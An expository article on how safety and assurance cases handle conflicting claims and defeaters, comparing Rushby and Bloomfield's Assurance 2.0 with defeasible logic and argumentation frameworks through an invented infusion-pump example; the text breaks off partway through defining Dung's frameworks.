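# Conflicts in safety arguments: resolving them or reasoning while they stand

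## Safety cases, defeaters and kinds of conflict

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers and safety engineers write it, and independent assessors and certification authorities read it when deciding whether to accept the system. Many industries have long used safety cases, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies them to the most capable AI models.

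The parts of a safety case can conflict. For example, a test may support a claim while a field report contradicts it and a reviewer doubts that the test has much relevance to the claim. Engineers and logicians disagree about how such a case can be used. Some hold that it should not support a decision until someone has resolved every conflict. Others would draw conclusions while conflicts remain, isolate the conflicts, or treat them as reducing confidence in the case.

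### What a safety case contains

Many authors use the wider term "assurance case", which also covers properties such as security. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) explains the format by describing earlier approaches to safety. At first, investigators studied an accident, and regulators then required whatever practice would have prevented it. This works well for building codes but poorly for unprecedented designs. Later guidelines set objectives and left engineers more freedom in how to meet them. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explain why meeting them makes the software good enough, as a safety case must.

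Rushby divides a case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a true-or-false statement, and the top claim is what the whole case is meant to establish. Evidence includes test results, analyses and records of how the engineers designed and built the system. An argument step leads from evidence or lower claims to a higher claim. In one of Rushby's examples, taken from the DO-178C rules on reviewing requirements, the higher claim is that the software requirements correctly represent the requirements for the whole system. The two lower claims supporting it are that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements and that the software requirements contain nothing extraneous.

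An argument step is deductive if the higher claim must be true whenever the lower ones are. Rushby calls a step inductive if the lower claims strongly justify the higher one without guaranteeing it. In 2015 he considered safety cases inductive arguments, because nobody can examine every circumstance a system will meet. In Assurance 2.0, the method he later developed with Robin Bloomfield, steps should be deductive. Much of the disagreement about conflicts results from this choice between inductive and deductive steps.

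Two graphical notations are in wide use.

- Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, draws claims as rectangles, the reasoning between them as parallelograms and references to evidence as circles.
- Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard, has similar elements with the arrows reversed, and puts more weight on the written justification of each argument step.

Neither notation makes an argument true. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's (SCSC's) *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) explicitly states that the diagram documents what the author asserts and that the reader still has to judge it. SCSC's companion *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) therefore addresses people who review, approve and use these cases as well as those who create them.

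Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare an assurance case to a court case, where attorneys explain to a jury why the fingerprints or the witnesses support a verdict. Unlike a court case, a safety case has no opposing side unless a developer or reviewer takes that role, and people who have spent years on a system tend to notice whatever confirms that it works. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, therefore want developers to raise doubts about their own case on purpose. A reason to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence is usually called a "defeater".

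### How the parts of a case conflict

The simplest conflict is between two claims that contradict each other. SCSC's GSN standard gives the example of a safety case with a claim that a certain failure has never occurred, when an old incident report shows that it has.

Bloomfield and colleagues use "counter-evidence" for something slightly different: evidence that contradicts the claim it was meant to support. For example, a team runs a test to show that the software meets a requirement, and the software fails. The failed result is already in the case, where the supporting evidence should have been. SCSC uses the term more widely, for any evidence against part of an argument, and regards the search for it as one of the hardest parts of the work. The search has no natural stopping point, and a reviewer needs to know the field well to notice that something is missing.

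People can also accept all the evidence and still disagree about a step in the argument. Rushby describes a component whose developers argue that it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. The conclusion that it is safe holds only if the component has no other mode of operation. A reviewer who thinks of another mode can accept all three claims and still dispute that they establish the conclusion. SCSC warns that reviewers can easily misplace such an objection by marking a piece of evidence as faulty when the evidence is sound and the fault lies in how it was used. Nobody can then tell which other parts of the case the objection should affect.

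A safety case may also face doubts, which Bloomfield and colleagues treat as defeaters that nobody has investigated yet. A doubt may be as vague as their example, "I think there is something wrong here". The investigator either dismisses it or makes it specific, for instance by objecting that the justification for a particular step is inadequate. A defeater is sustained if it is shown to be true and refuted if it is shown to be false. A gap in confidence like this is only loosely a "conflict", because a doubt alone contradicts nothing, but it leaves the person who must approve the system in much the same position as a contradiction would, with an unanswered objection.

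*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds "contextual doubt" to the categories of doubt in Assurance 2.0. It covers assumptions about the environment in which people will use the system.

Another way to sort defeaters is by origin. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) does this for cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software) and identifies seven broad categories. One is logical fallacies: circular arguments, arguments from something irrelevant, and arguments from too little evidence. Sorting by origin helps people find defeaters, but which part of the case a defeater challenges matters more for deciding how it affects the case.

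However defeaters are classified, a reviewer needs to know why someone raised a defeater and, above all, why someone dismissed it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a record of each defeater's rationale, assumptions and severity. A case can fill up with superficial defeaters that only inflate confidence, but a written rationale at least gives the reviewer something to audit.

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters

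Defeaters are usually classified by what they attack, using the distinction between rebutting and undercutting that the philosopher John Pollock introduced in 1974. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) starts from two kinds of reason. A conclusive reason logically entails its conclusion, while a prima facie reason only creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, which further information can defeat.

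A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying the conclusion. The incident report rebuts the claim that the failure has never occurred.

An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between a reason and its conclusion. In Pollock's example, an object looks red to an observer, which is a prima facie reason for her to think it is red. She then learns that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. She should no longer infer that the object is red, because she has lost her ground for thinking that it would not look red unless it were. But she has learned nothing that suggests it is some other colour, and it may still be red.

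The GSN standard gives a more everyday example. Suppose we conclude that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, then learn that it is on a private road. The speed is still correct, but the conclusion no longer follows. The same thing happens in a safety case when engineers support a claim about one version of the software with tests of an earlier version.

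Pollock thought these two were enough to describe every relation of defeat. Other writers added attacks on premises, which Prakken (2010), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, calls undermining and credits to two independent works of 1993, one by Gerard Vreeswijk and one by Elvang-Gøransson and co-workers. Whether the third category is necessary depends on where premises come from. If somebody inferred the premise from something else, an attack on it rebuts or undercuts that earlier inference, and Pollock's two categories are enough. But evidence in a safety case, such as a log or a test report, often enters the argument as a premise with no earlier inference shown, so a separate word for doubting it is convenient.

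Goodenough and colleagues brought the three terms into a theory of confidence in assurance cases. They write the typical argument step as

*if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …*

where E is the evidence, C the claim, and each of R, S and T a defeater of one of the three types. The dots matter as much as the letters, because nobody ever has the complete list of exceptions, just as no hazard analysis finds every hazard. In their definitions, a rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, an undercutting defeater gives conditions under which the claim may be false although the premises are true, and an undermining defeater invalidates a premise. In the slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) ties undermining more closely to doubts about whether the evidence is valid, which is the sense that suits safety cases best.

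A single argument can be open to all three kinds of attack. Prakken shows this with the argument from expert opinion, which safety cases use whenever they rely on an engineer's judgement instead of a measurement. It concludes that a statement is true because an expert in a field asserts it and the statement belongs to that field. Showing that she is not an expert in that field, or that she asserted nothing that implies the statement, undermines the argument by removing a premise. Showing that she is biased, or that she had no evidence for what she told the team, undercuts it. Another expert's assertion of the opposite rebuts it.

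A sustained rebutting defeater also counts against the claim itself, whereas a sustained undercutting or undermining defeater only removes support for it. In the latter case, whether the claim is true remains open, and other evidence may still support it.

Prakken points out that a deductive inference can be attacked only through its premises. To make the step in the speeding example deductive, its author would have to add a premise, "and the limit applies on this road". The objection that the road is private would then undermine this premise instead of undercutting the step. The objection still stands, but the author now has to state and defend an assumption that the looser argument left unspoken. Authors may not be able to do this for every exception. SCSC advises reviewers to use undercutting "with some judgement", because someone can in theory always undercut an inductive step, and the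 pursuit of a fully deductive argument might never end.

The GSN standard uses "undercutting" and "rebuttal" in two ways, so anyone reading a real GSN case should check which one its author meant. The standard's advice on reviewing follows Pollock's usage. In its advice on drawing challenges, "undercutting" means a challenge that cites a piece of evidence directly, and "rebuttal" means a challenge with a supporting argument of its own. According to a footnote, the next version will remove this discrepancy.

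### Contradictory premises and nonmonotonic reasoning

Contradictory premises are useless in classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematical proof, because every statement follows from them. Suppose somebody has accepted both P and not-P, and let Q be any other statement. "P or Q" follows from P, and Q then follows from "P or Q" and not-P.

1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true.
2. Not-P is true as well, so P cannot be what makes "P or Q" true.
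3. Therefore Q is true.

Logicians call this explosion. The derivation works for any Q. If a safety case contained both "this failure has occurred" and "this failure has not occurred" as premises, classical logic would yield "the system is safe" and, by the same three lines, "the system is unsafe". Every claim would follow, so deriving a particular claim would be no evidence for it. Some systems built for defeasible reasoning have the same weakness. Prakken observes that inconsistent premises typically make a system "collapse" if it allows attacks on inference steps but not on premises.

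Explosion is a serious difficulty, but it requires an outright contradiction among the accepted premises. "The vehicle is travelling at 80 mph" and "the vehicle is on a private road" can both be true, so they don't cause it. Many undercutting defeaters create no contradiction either, nor do doubts that nobody has yet turned into a counter-claim. In these cases, the problem with continuing to reason is that the conclusion may have lost its support without anyone withdrawing it.

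Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Everyday reasoning is often nonmonotonic. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies. When they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the conclusion, even though it was reasonable to draw it at first.

To tell the same story in classical logic, someone writes down "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly". Once we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we can conclude that Tweety does not fly, but we can't withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies. This is a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. We can change the first rule to "all birds except penguins fly", but then we have to think about ostriches and birds with broken wings. The alternative is to write "birds usually fly" and use a logic that lets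 an exception cancel the conclusion. This second kind of reasoning is called defeasible, because conclusions that are reasonable now may have to be withdrawn when we get new information.

Goodenough and colleagues hold that the argument in an assurance case is in general defeasible, as the "usually" and the "unless" in their formula indicate. That view leads naturally to formal systems designed for conflict, such as argumentation frameworks, which determine which arguments remain acceptable given the attacks between them. Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of birds and penguins to draw the opposite conclusion. Such logics are used to work out what follows from contradictory premises or from rules with exceptions. In their view, those concerns do not apply in the same way to a safety case, whose authors should repair it when a defeater turns out to be true.

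Giving up classical logic also means losing something Rushby values, its separation of reasoning from subject matter. People who agree on the premises and the rules must accept the conclusion, whatever the argument is about. He accepts that safety cases may need to adjust classical logic, but he does not want them to abandon it.

### The pump example

An invented example makes it possible to compare the different views on the same facts. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a dose that the staff set. The safety case for one such pump includes this claim:

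- **Claim C:** the pump never exceeds the set dose.

Three further items bear on it.

- **Argument A:** the manufacturer ran 10,000 bench tests without an overdose, and these tests support C.
- **Report F:** a hospital log shows that a pump of this model gave an overdose.
- **Reply L:** the sensor behind the log was faulty.

F rebuts C, since a single overdose makes a claim with "never" in it false. F is consistent with the bench tests, all 10,000 of which may have gone exactly as the manufacturer recorded. L undermines F by giving a reason to distrust the log, without showing whether the pump gave an overdose that day.

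In version 1 of the example, nothing attacks L. In version 2, F and L attack each other, because each depends on an instrument that was broken if the other is right. L depends on a meter that the manufacturer's engineers used to check the hospital's sensor. F now includes the hospital's finding that the meter was the broken instrument, and that finding depends on the sensor. Nobody has any other information about either device.

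In both versions the tests are on file, and so is the log. May anyone conclude anything about C while F stands?

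## The view that every conflict must be resolved

Engineers who want every conflict resolved hold that nobody may conclude that the pump never exceeds the set dose while report F stands. They would send the manufacturer to find out what happened in the hospital. Rushby's general rule, stated in 2015, is that developers and reviewers who find incomplete, inconsistent or disputed material in a case should resolve the problem, record their reasoning, and then derive the conclusion with conventional logic. They should not use a defeasible logic to calculate a "reasonable" conclusion from the material as it is.

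### Why builders should fix a conflict

Rushby accepts that reasoning from inconsistent information has good uses. A robot still has to plan its next move when one of its programs reports a person in view, another reports several people, and a third reports an inanimate heat source. An emergency physician revises her diagnosis and treatment as test results arrive, and a jury has to reach a verdict on contradictory accounts. People who argue about ethics may never agree on their premises.

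Unlike a jury, someone who writes a safety case can usually go back and run another test, rewrite a claim or alter the system. Rushby imagines the objection that subclaims strong enough to imply a claim may have poor evidence, so a team would do better with well-evidenced subclaims that only suggest it. He calls this a false dilemma and considers neither argument satisfactory. If a team can't find a better argument for the system as designed, he says, it should "change its design".

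One of his examples shows what can go wrong when a logic resolves a conflict. A reviewer objects to the premise that all men are mortal because he owns a CD called "The Immortal James Brown". Defeasible logics that give priority to the more specific of two conflicting premises would imply that James Brown is not mortal. If somebody then points out that James Brown is dead, two equally specific premises conflict, and the logic needs another rule to choose between them. A reviewer who looked into the objection would have found that "immortal" in the CD's title is a figure of speech.

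The argument is strongest before a system enters service, when delay costs little besides money. A hospital that already uses the pump can't redesign it and has to decide today whether to keep using it. Its position resembles that of the physician in Rushby's own examples. If every conflict must be resolved, the hospital can conclude that the safety case no longer supports the pump, but it gets no guidance on what to do with the patients connected to one.

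### From defeasible arguments to conventional logic

In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) called the argument in a safety case defeasible, meaning only that people may revise it. He considered special logics for defeasible reasoning unnecessary for safety cases, and even undesirable. If a safety case concerned Tweety, he wrote, its assessors would want a warning that their premises about flight were inconsistent. They should then agree on the facts about Tweety and reason classically from those facts.

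In their place he proposed a switch for every premise. A premise *p* becomes

*¬d → p*

which reads "if the defeater *d* is off, then *p*". A reviewer who doubts *p* turns *d* on, and a theorem prover shows whether the top claim still follows without *p*. Rushby tries this on a control system with three hazards. The reviewers worry that two of the hazards might occur together, so the developers add the joint hazard to the case, with a premise that handling each one separately is enough to handle both.

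1. The reviewers doubt this premise and turn on its defeater. The prover can no longer derive that the system is safe.
2. The developers add a new line of support, which is that an earlier, similar system handled a similar joint hazard. The proof succeeds again.
3. The reviewers doubt that the earlier system was similar enough, and turn on that defeater as well. The proof fails.
4. The developers reply that the two lines of support are independent and that together they are sufficient. The reviewers agree, and replace their two settings with the constraint that the defeaters are not both true. The proof succeeds.

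At the end, the reviewers still doubt each line of support on its own, so the example comes closer to reasoning with open doubts than Rushby's general statements suggest. But the proof is still classical. Whichever defeater is true, the other line of support shows that the system handles the joint hazard. The reviewers did have to establish that the two lines do not fail together.

By 2015 Rushby had made the position more precise. He wrote that reviewers might conceivably propose defeaters and use a defeasible logic to work out the consequences, but only "for the purpose of investigation, not evaluation". On this view, a logic that tolerates conflict may help people explore a safety case but should play no part in deciding whether to accept it.

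### Deductive steps and the unknown gap

If a team has to resolve every conflict, it needs to know when an argument step is beyond reasonable objection. Rushby writes a step that falls short of proof as

*p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ suggest c*

where the *p*s are the lower claims and *c* is the higher one. He assumes that some missing statement *a* would turn this into a deductive step:

*a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ imply c*

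If nobody can imagine such a repair, the original step is a fallacy. If the people making the case know anything about *a*, it would be irresponsible not to add it to the case. If they know nothing about it, they cannot estimate how much doubt it leaves. A step that only suggests its conclusion therefore leaves an unknown amount of doubt. In the earlier example of the component that is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition, *a* is the statement that the component has no other mode.

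There is an obvious reply. People can know how often a certain kind of analysis misses something without knowing what it has missed this time. Rushby's method does have a place for such knowledge, as he explains in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020). Suppose a team argues that a system is safe because it has dealt with every hazard on its list. The team adds the claim that the list is complete, which makes the step deductive, and supports that claim with evidence about the hazard analysis: the method, how diligently the analysts applied it, and how well it has worked in the past. The doubt is as large as before, but it now attaches to a stated claim with its own evidence, where a reviewer can get at it. (Whether anyone can list every condition that a step depends on is a separate dispute.)

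Rushby wants to confine all uncertainty to the evidence and keep it out of the reasoning above. Assessors weigh the evidence for each low-level claim, and once the weight passes a threshold, they treat the claim as a settled fact and use only logic from there. A reviewer of a deductive step only has to decide whether the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are, and she can review the steps one at a time. With steps that are not deductive, it is never clear when the support is sufficient, and authors are tempted to keep adding material "just in case".

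Rushby also expects deductive steps to have a psychological benefit. The writer lists the conditions for each step and declares that "this is where we make our stand", which invites reviewers to attack. With a loose step, the writer instead concedes that there may be conditions he has not mentioned. Rushby admits that, as philosophy, the declaration is hubris. He offers no evidence that reviewers respond as he expects, and in 2015 he called making every step deductive a radical proposal that nobody had yet shown to be feasible.

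### Indefeasibility

A deductive argument with good evidence can still go wrong if everybody has overlooked a reason for doubt. Rushby takes the remaining requirement from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Bertrand Russell described a case that challenges this definition. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet few people would say she knows the time.

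A safety case can succeed by the same kind of luck. If the rig in the pump manufacturer's laboratory could not register an overdose, all 10,000 tests would pass, and the pump might happen to be safe anyway. Rushby argues that Alice's justification was too weak because it ignored the possibility of a faulty clock. He therefore asks for an indefeasible justification. Strictly, this means no new information would make us withdraw our belief in the case. More realistically, it means we can't imagine any that would.

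Rushby defines a safety case as sound if it is indefeasible in this sense, its reasoning steps are deductive, and the weight of its evidence passes the threshold. The evidence can still be imperfect. Testing always leaves some possibilities untried, but a team can manage that weakness by testing more, or by adding an analysis that covers every execution of the software for a limited set of properties. Rushby calls this "graduated" defeat. In "noetic" defeat, the whole basis of the evidence is flawed, for example because the team tested the wrong version or could not reliably tell a pass from a failure. More tests would not help, and the team has to eliminate the problem.

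Rushby thinks defeaters become easier to handle as a case matures, despite the worry that the search for them would never end or that hostile reviewers could invent them indefinitely. The developers will already have considered most objections and recorded their answers, so they can quickly dismiss a new objection that resembles an old one. This is plausible for repetitive objections, but recorded answers help less with an unfamiliar one, such as an unexpected field report.

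### True, false and unsupported

Assurance 2.0 turns these requirements into a procedure. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) say that development and evaluation should both stop when the case is indefeasible. They tolerate uninvestigated doubts while a team is building its case, but want them resolved for the final evaluation. A step in the case can have a side-claim, which states the condition that makes the step deductive, for instance that the listed modes are the only ones.

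Bloomfield and colleagues set out how this software should assess a case that contains defeaters. Every claim gets one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" covers both claims that nobody has argued for yet and claims under challenge. The calculation is meant to identify which parts of a case people are still contesting, not to decide who is right.

| What bears on a claim | Its state | Value of the claim |
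|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | Unsupported |
| A justified assumption | | True |
| Lower claims and any side-claim | All true | True |
| | Anything else | Unsupported |
| Evidence, for a claim about what it means | Strongly for the claim | True |
| | Neutral | Unsupported |
| | Strongly against the claim | False |
| An ordinary defeater | False | As if the defeater were absent |
| | True or unsupported | Unsupported |
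| An exact defeater | True | False |
| | False | True |
| | Unsupported | Unsupported |

An ordinary defeater need not contradict the claim it targets, because it may show only that the argument for the claim is bad. Even a true defeater therefore makes the claim unsupported rather than false, but it does so regardless of how much support the claim had. A vague doubt that nobody has investigated has the same effect, so one reviewer's suspicion can leave the top claim unsupported.

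The software assumes that every step is sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a tick-box because a defeater records why the reviewer objected. But the assumption is worrying because a step that no reviewer has read receives the same value as one that several reviewers have examined and accepted.

An exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim it points to. The software does not interpret English, so the user must declare that a defeater is exact. The target then takes the opposite value, so if "the light is faulty" is false, "the light is not faulty" is true. In principle the target should have no supporting argument of its own. If it has one, the software ignores that argument and marks it as such. Exact defeaters also allow eliminative argumentation, which means trying to establish a claim by refuting the reasons it might be false.

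### Counter-evidence, and why "false" does not travel upward

Counter-evidence can make a claim false without any defeater. Assurance 2.0 separates what a piece of evidence is, a claim about something measured ("we ran these tests, with these results"), from what it means, a claim about something useful ("the software meets its requirements"). *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The measurements were right, but this conclusion was wrong because the counts came only from planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so Abraham Wald advised putting the armour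 where there were no holes.

To judge what evidence means, assessors can ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure, which the statistician I. J. Good used, is

*log [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]*

where *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim. Suppose that a test has a 90% chance of passing if the software is correct and a 9% chance if it is not. A pass scores log₁₀(0.90/0.09) = 1, which supports the claim. A failure scores log₁₀(0.10/0.91), or about −0.96, and counts against it. Assessors do not have to use numbers, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider it enough to think the comparison through. If the evidence is strongly negative, the useful claim is false, provided that the measured claim and any side-claim are true.

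When a lower claim is false, the higher claim becomes unsupported, but it may still be true. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that inferring its falsity would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, since nothing follows about B from "if A then B" and "not A". Suppose a step concludes that a pump is safe if its valve and its alarm both work. A broken alarm removes this argument for safety, but the pump may still be safe for another reason. The inference would be valid if the lower claims were equivalent to the higher one, but the software can't determine whether they are. A user who wants to conclude that the higher claim is false has to restate the argument with an exact defeater.

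Their worked example combines the rules. An electrician has installed a light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. A side-claim states that nothing else matters. A reviewer attaches an ordinary defeater to the side-claim: the parts work now, but any of them may soon fail. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-life LED, and an exact defeater makes "the bulb will wear out" false. But nobody has investigated whether the switch or the wiring will fail, so the reviewer's defeater is unsupported. The side-claim is therefore unsupported too, and so is the claim that the light is OK. The electrician has answered the objection about the bulb, but the case is still open and now needs a part about future failures.

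The GSN standard has a similar graphical notation for challenges, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that it lacks the third value and leaves experts to judge how a challenge affects the rest of the case.

### Three ways to settle a defeater

A case is closed only when it has no active defeaters and no unsupported claims. Bloomfield and colleagues give a team three ways to deal with a defeater.

A team can refute a defeater by showing that it is false. The rest of the safety case then stays unchanged, and the team can keep the defeater on file for the next person who has the same worry.

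If the defeater is true, the team has to change the case and perhaps the system. It might add a missing premise, weaken a claim that was too strong, or fit a monitor that detects the dangerous condition and masks it. The team can then mark the defeater as "addressed", after which the software treats it as a comment.

The team can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt, with a written justification that the risk is small enough. The calculation counts an accepted defeater as false, so the claim above it can be true, just as if the team had refuted the defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* that a team must eventually refute ordinary defeaters or accept them as residual risks.

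This last option qualifies the claim that every conflict must be resolved. Assurance 2.0 requires a decision about every conflict, but the decision may be to accept it. This differs from reasoning around a conflict because a named doubt has a recorded justification, which a reviewer can reject.

### The rules applied to the pump

Let F be the claim that a pump of this model gave an overdose on the occasion in the hospital log, and assume that assessors accept the 10,000 bench tests as strong evidence for C. Before anyone raises L, the log makes F true. F is an ordinary defeater of C, so C is unsupported. Although one overdose contradicts "never", F is not an exact defeater, because the precise negation of C is that the pump sometimes exceeds the set dose, and F describes a single occasion. If F were marked as exact and then turned out false, the rules would make C true just because the pump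 gave no overdose on that occasion.

In version 1, the manufacturer replies with L, the claim that the sensor behind the log was faulty, and nothing attacks L. L is a true ordinary defeater, so by the published table F goes from true to unsupported. C remains unsupported because an unsupported defeater still blocks its target.

L has made a difference, because the team's next task depends on the value of F. While F was true, the manufacturer had to revise its case and possibly its pump. Now that F is unsupported, the team has to find out more about F. Suppose the hospital kept the syringe from that day and weighs it, and the weight shows that the patient received the set dose. The team can then replace L with an exact defeater of F, the claim that the pump did not give an overdose on that occasion. This claim is true, so F is false, and C is true again because the bench tests support it.

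| Objection to F | Value of F | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| None | True | Unsupported |
| Version 1: the sensor was faulty (ordinary defeater) | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Version 1: the syringe shows the set dose (exact defeater) | False | True |
| Version 2: F and L attack each other | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A drawback of the exact defeater is that the software ignores F's own support, the hospital log, once the defeater points to F. The people who mark the defeater as exact must therefore have already decided that the syringe outweighs the log. They could make that judgement more visible by treating the syringe as counter-evidence to F and weighing it together with the log in one step.

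In version 2, F and L are ordinary defeaters of each other. The table has no special rule for mutual defeat, and none is necessary here. An ordinary defeater can never make its target false, so neither F nor L can be false. Each leaves the other unsupported, and C is unsupported too. The engineers need information from another source, such as the syringe or a third instrument to check the other two.

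The text around the table gives a different result for version 1. Bloomfield and colleagues write in their introduction that a defeater is refuted, and drops out of the main case, once there is a good argument for another defeater aimed at it or at part of its support. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat this in their later paper, but the rules they give there do not produce that result. On this reading, L refutes F, and C is true. A user could also get the same result by manually marking F as addressed, although that label was intended for defeaters overcome by a change to the case.

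Philosophers' use of indefeasibility seems to favour the prose. In a standard example that Rushby recounts, we see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother says that he was away and that his identical twin was in the library. Her statement would defeat our belief that Tom stole the book, but she has dementia, which defeats her statement. Discrediting the witness is enough to restore the belief, just as discrediting the sensor would be enough in the pump example.

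For a safety case, the table is the better guide. A faulty sensor removes the reason to believe there was an overdose, but gives no reason to believe there wasn't one. F then has the same status as an uninvestigated doubt, and Assurance 2.0 does not allow a case to be completed while such a doubt remains. If the manufacturer can't find a syringe or anything like it, it can accept F as a residual doubt, but this would be hard to justify when F is a possible overdose and C is the claim that overdoses never occur. The manufacturer would do better to replace C with a claim about how rarely overdoses occur, or to add a device that stops the pump when the flow is too high.

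### Finding contested claims with answer set programming

Bloomfield and colleagues also translate their rules into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming, so that a solver called s(CASP) can apply them. An ordinary step becomes a rule of this form:

`parent_claim :- subclaims, sideclaims, -defeater`

The higher claim is true if the lower claims and side-claims are true and the defeater is false. If there is no defeater, the last term is absent. The minus sign stands for strict negation, which requires a proof that the defeater is false. Answer set programming also has a weaker negation, which holds whenever the solver fails to prove something. "Unsupported" corresponds to a claim that the solver can prove neither true nor false.

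In version 1 of the pump example, whether L makes C true depends on the choice of negation. With strict negation, C needs a proof that F is false, which L does not provide. With the weaker negation, C would need only the absence of a proof of F, so L would be enough to make C true, as in the authors' prose.

Answer set programming is nonmonotonic, so a new fact can remove an old conclusion. The method's authors reject using nonmonotonic logic in safety cases to work out what to believe while premises conflict, but they use the solver to find the claims that people are still contesting. This use fits Rushby's allowance for investigation. In May 2024 the software still lagged behind the theory and could not handle false claims, but Bloomfield and Rushby later described a plugin that applies the rules to cases with defeaters.

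*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a fuller translation on a case for ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones. Users break each statement into an object, a property and an environment. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", for example, the object is "ArduCopter software", the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is where the drone will fly. The translation software then exports the top claim and its negation as two questions for the solver s(CASP). If s(CASP) can prove the claim, it returns the proof as an explanation. If it can prove the negation instead, it lists the unresolved defeaters responsible.

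Murugesan and colleagues used further rules to look for contradictions and omissions. One rule required evidence that the software meets its intent, is correct and does no unacceptable harm, and the solver showed which property was missing when the case lacked one. Another rule found that the case did not claim that anyone had completed the security assessment. These demonstrations cover parts of one case, and some of the failures are included to illustrate the output. The paper mentions positive feedback from people who tried the method on avionics and nuclear cases, but it does not report how many errors the solver found or missed, or compare the solver with human reviewers. In October 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby listed the paper as forthcoming in a special issue of *Theory and Practice of Logic Programming*.

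The solver can detect that two claims conflict, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks", only after someone who knows the field has written a rule defining them as incompatible. If the pump's safety case contained both "never exceeds the set dose" and "gave an overdose in March", and nobody had written such a rule or recorded the overdose as a defeater, s(CASP) would not detect the conflict.

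## The view that conclusions can be drawn while conflicts stand

With defeasible reasoning, the hospital can reach a provisional answer about the pump before anyone resolves the conflict. Someone lists the arguments on file and the objections to them, works out which conclusions survive, and withdraws a conclusion if a later objection defeats it.

Logicians have studied this kind of calculation in detail since the 1990s. Safety engineers seem to have used it very little, so most of what is known about applying it comes from neighbouring fields such as computer security.

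### Deciding on disputed evidence

People who assess risks rarely have time to settle every dispute. In *Risk assessment as an argumentation game*, Prakken, Ionita and Wieringa describe IT security assessors who work to a deadline, know the system's weaknesses mostly in qualitative terms, and have to consider deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Prakken and colleagues call such information "highly defeasible" and hard to quantify, so they prefer argumentation to Bayesian methods. Franqueira, Tun and colleagues also observe that incomplete information and limited resources force practitioners to settle for "good-enough security".

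Experts can also disagree without anyone being careless. A regulator deciding whether a chemical causes cancer may find that studies of cell cultures, animals and exposed people conflict, and another year of research might not reconcile them. Parsons, Fox and Coulson, in *Argumentation and risk assessment*, recommend argumentation for the many practical situations in which nobody can quantify the uncertainty.

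Reasoning while conflicts stand can also give a more informative answer than "open". An objection to a claim may have received a reply that nobody disputes, or one as doubtful as the objection itself. The published three-valued rules of Assurance 2.0 leave the claim unsupported in both cases, but someone deciding whether to keep a machine running would want to know which case applies.

### Rules with priorities

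Donald Nute's defeasible logic of 1994 is a good place to start. As Flora-2's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a guide to one logic programming system, explains, Nute's rules may contradict each other without making the whole set inconsistent. A rule with a higher priority can defeat one with a lower priority. For the pump, an engineer might write:

- *r₁*: if a pump passes 10,000 bench tests, it usually never exceeds the set dose.
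- *r₂*: if a hospital log shows an overdose, the pump usually does sometimes exceed the set dose.
- *r₂* has priority over *r₁*.

Both rules apply and their conclusions contradict each other, but the contradiction does not allow every statement to be derived. The priority lets the engineer conclude that the pump sometimes exceeds the set dose. Without it, she could draw neither rule's conclusion. If she then adds an exception to *r₂* for faulty sensors, and somebody shows that the sensor was faulty, *r₂* no longer applies and she can again draw the conclusion of *r₁*.

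Logicians have since produced many versions of defeasible logic, with subtle differences hidden in their proof theories. Flora-2 lets users write their own conditions for defeat and keep several sets of conditions in one knowledge base. This is convenient for programmers but might be less welcome to a certification authority, which would have to approve the logic as well as the safety case.

### Dung's argumentation frameworks

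Phan Minh Dung's theory of 1995 ignores what the arguments are about. An argumentation framework is just a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which, and anybody can draw it as points joined by arrows. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, give the standard definitions. For a set *S* of arguments:

- *S* is conflict-free if no argument in *S* attacks an argument in *S*.
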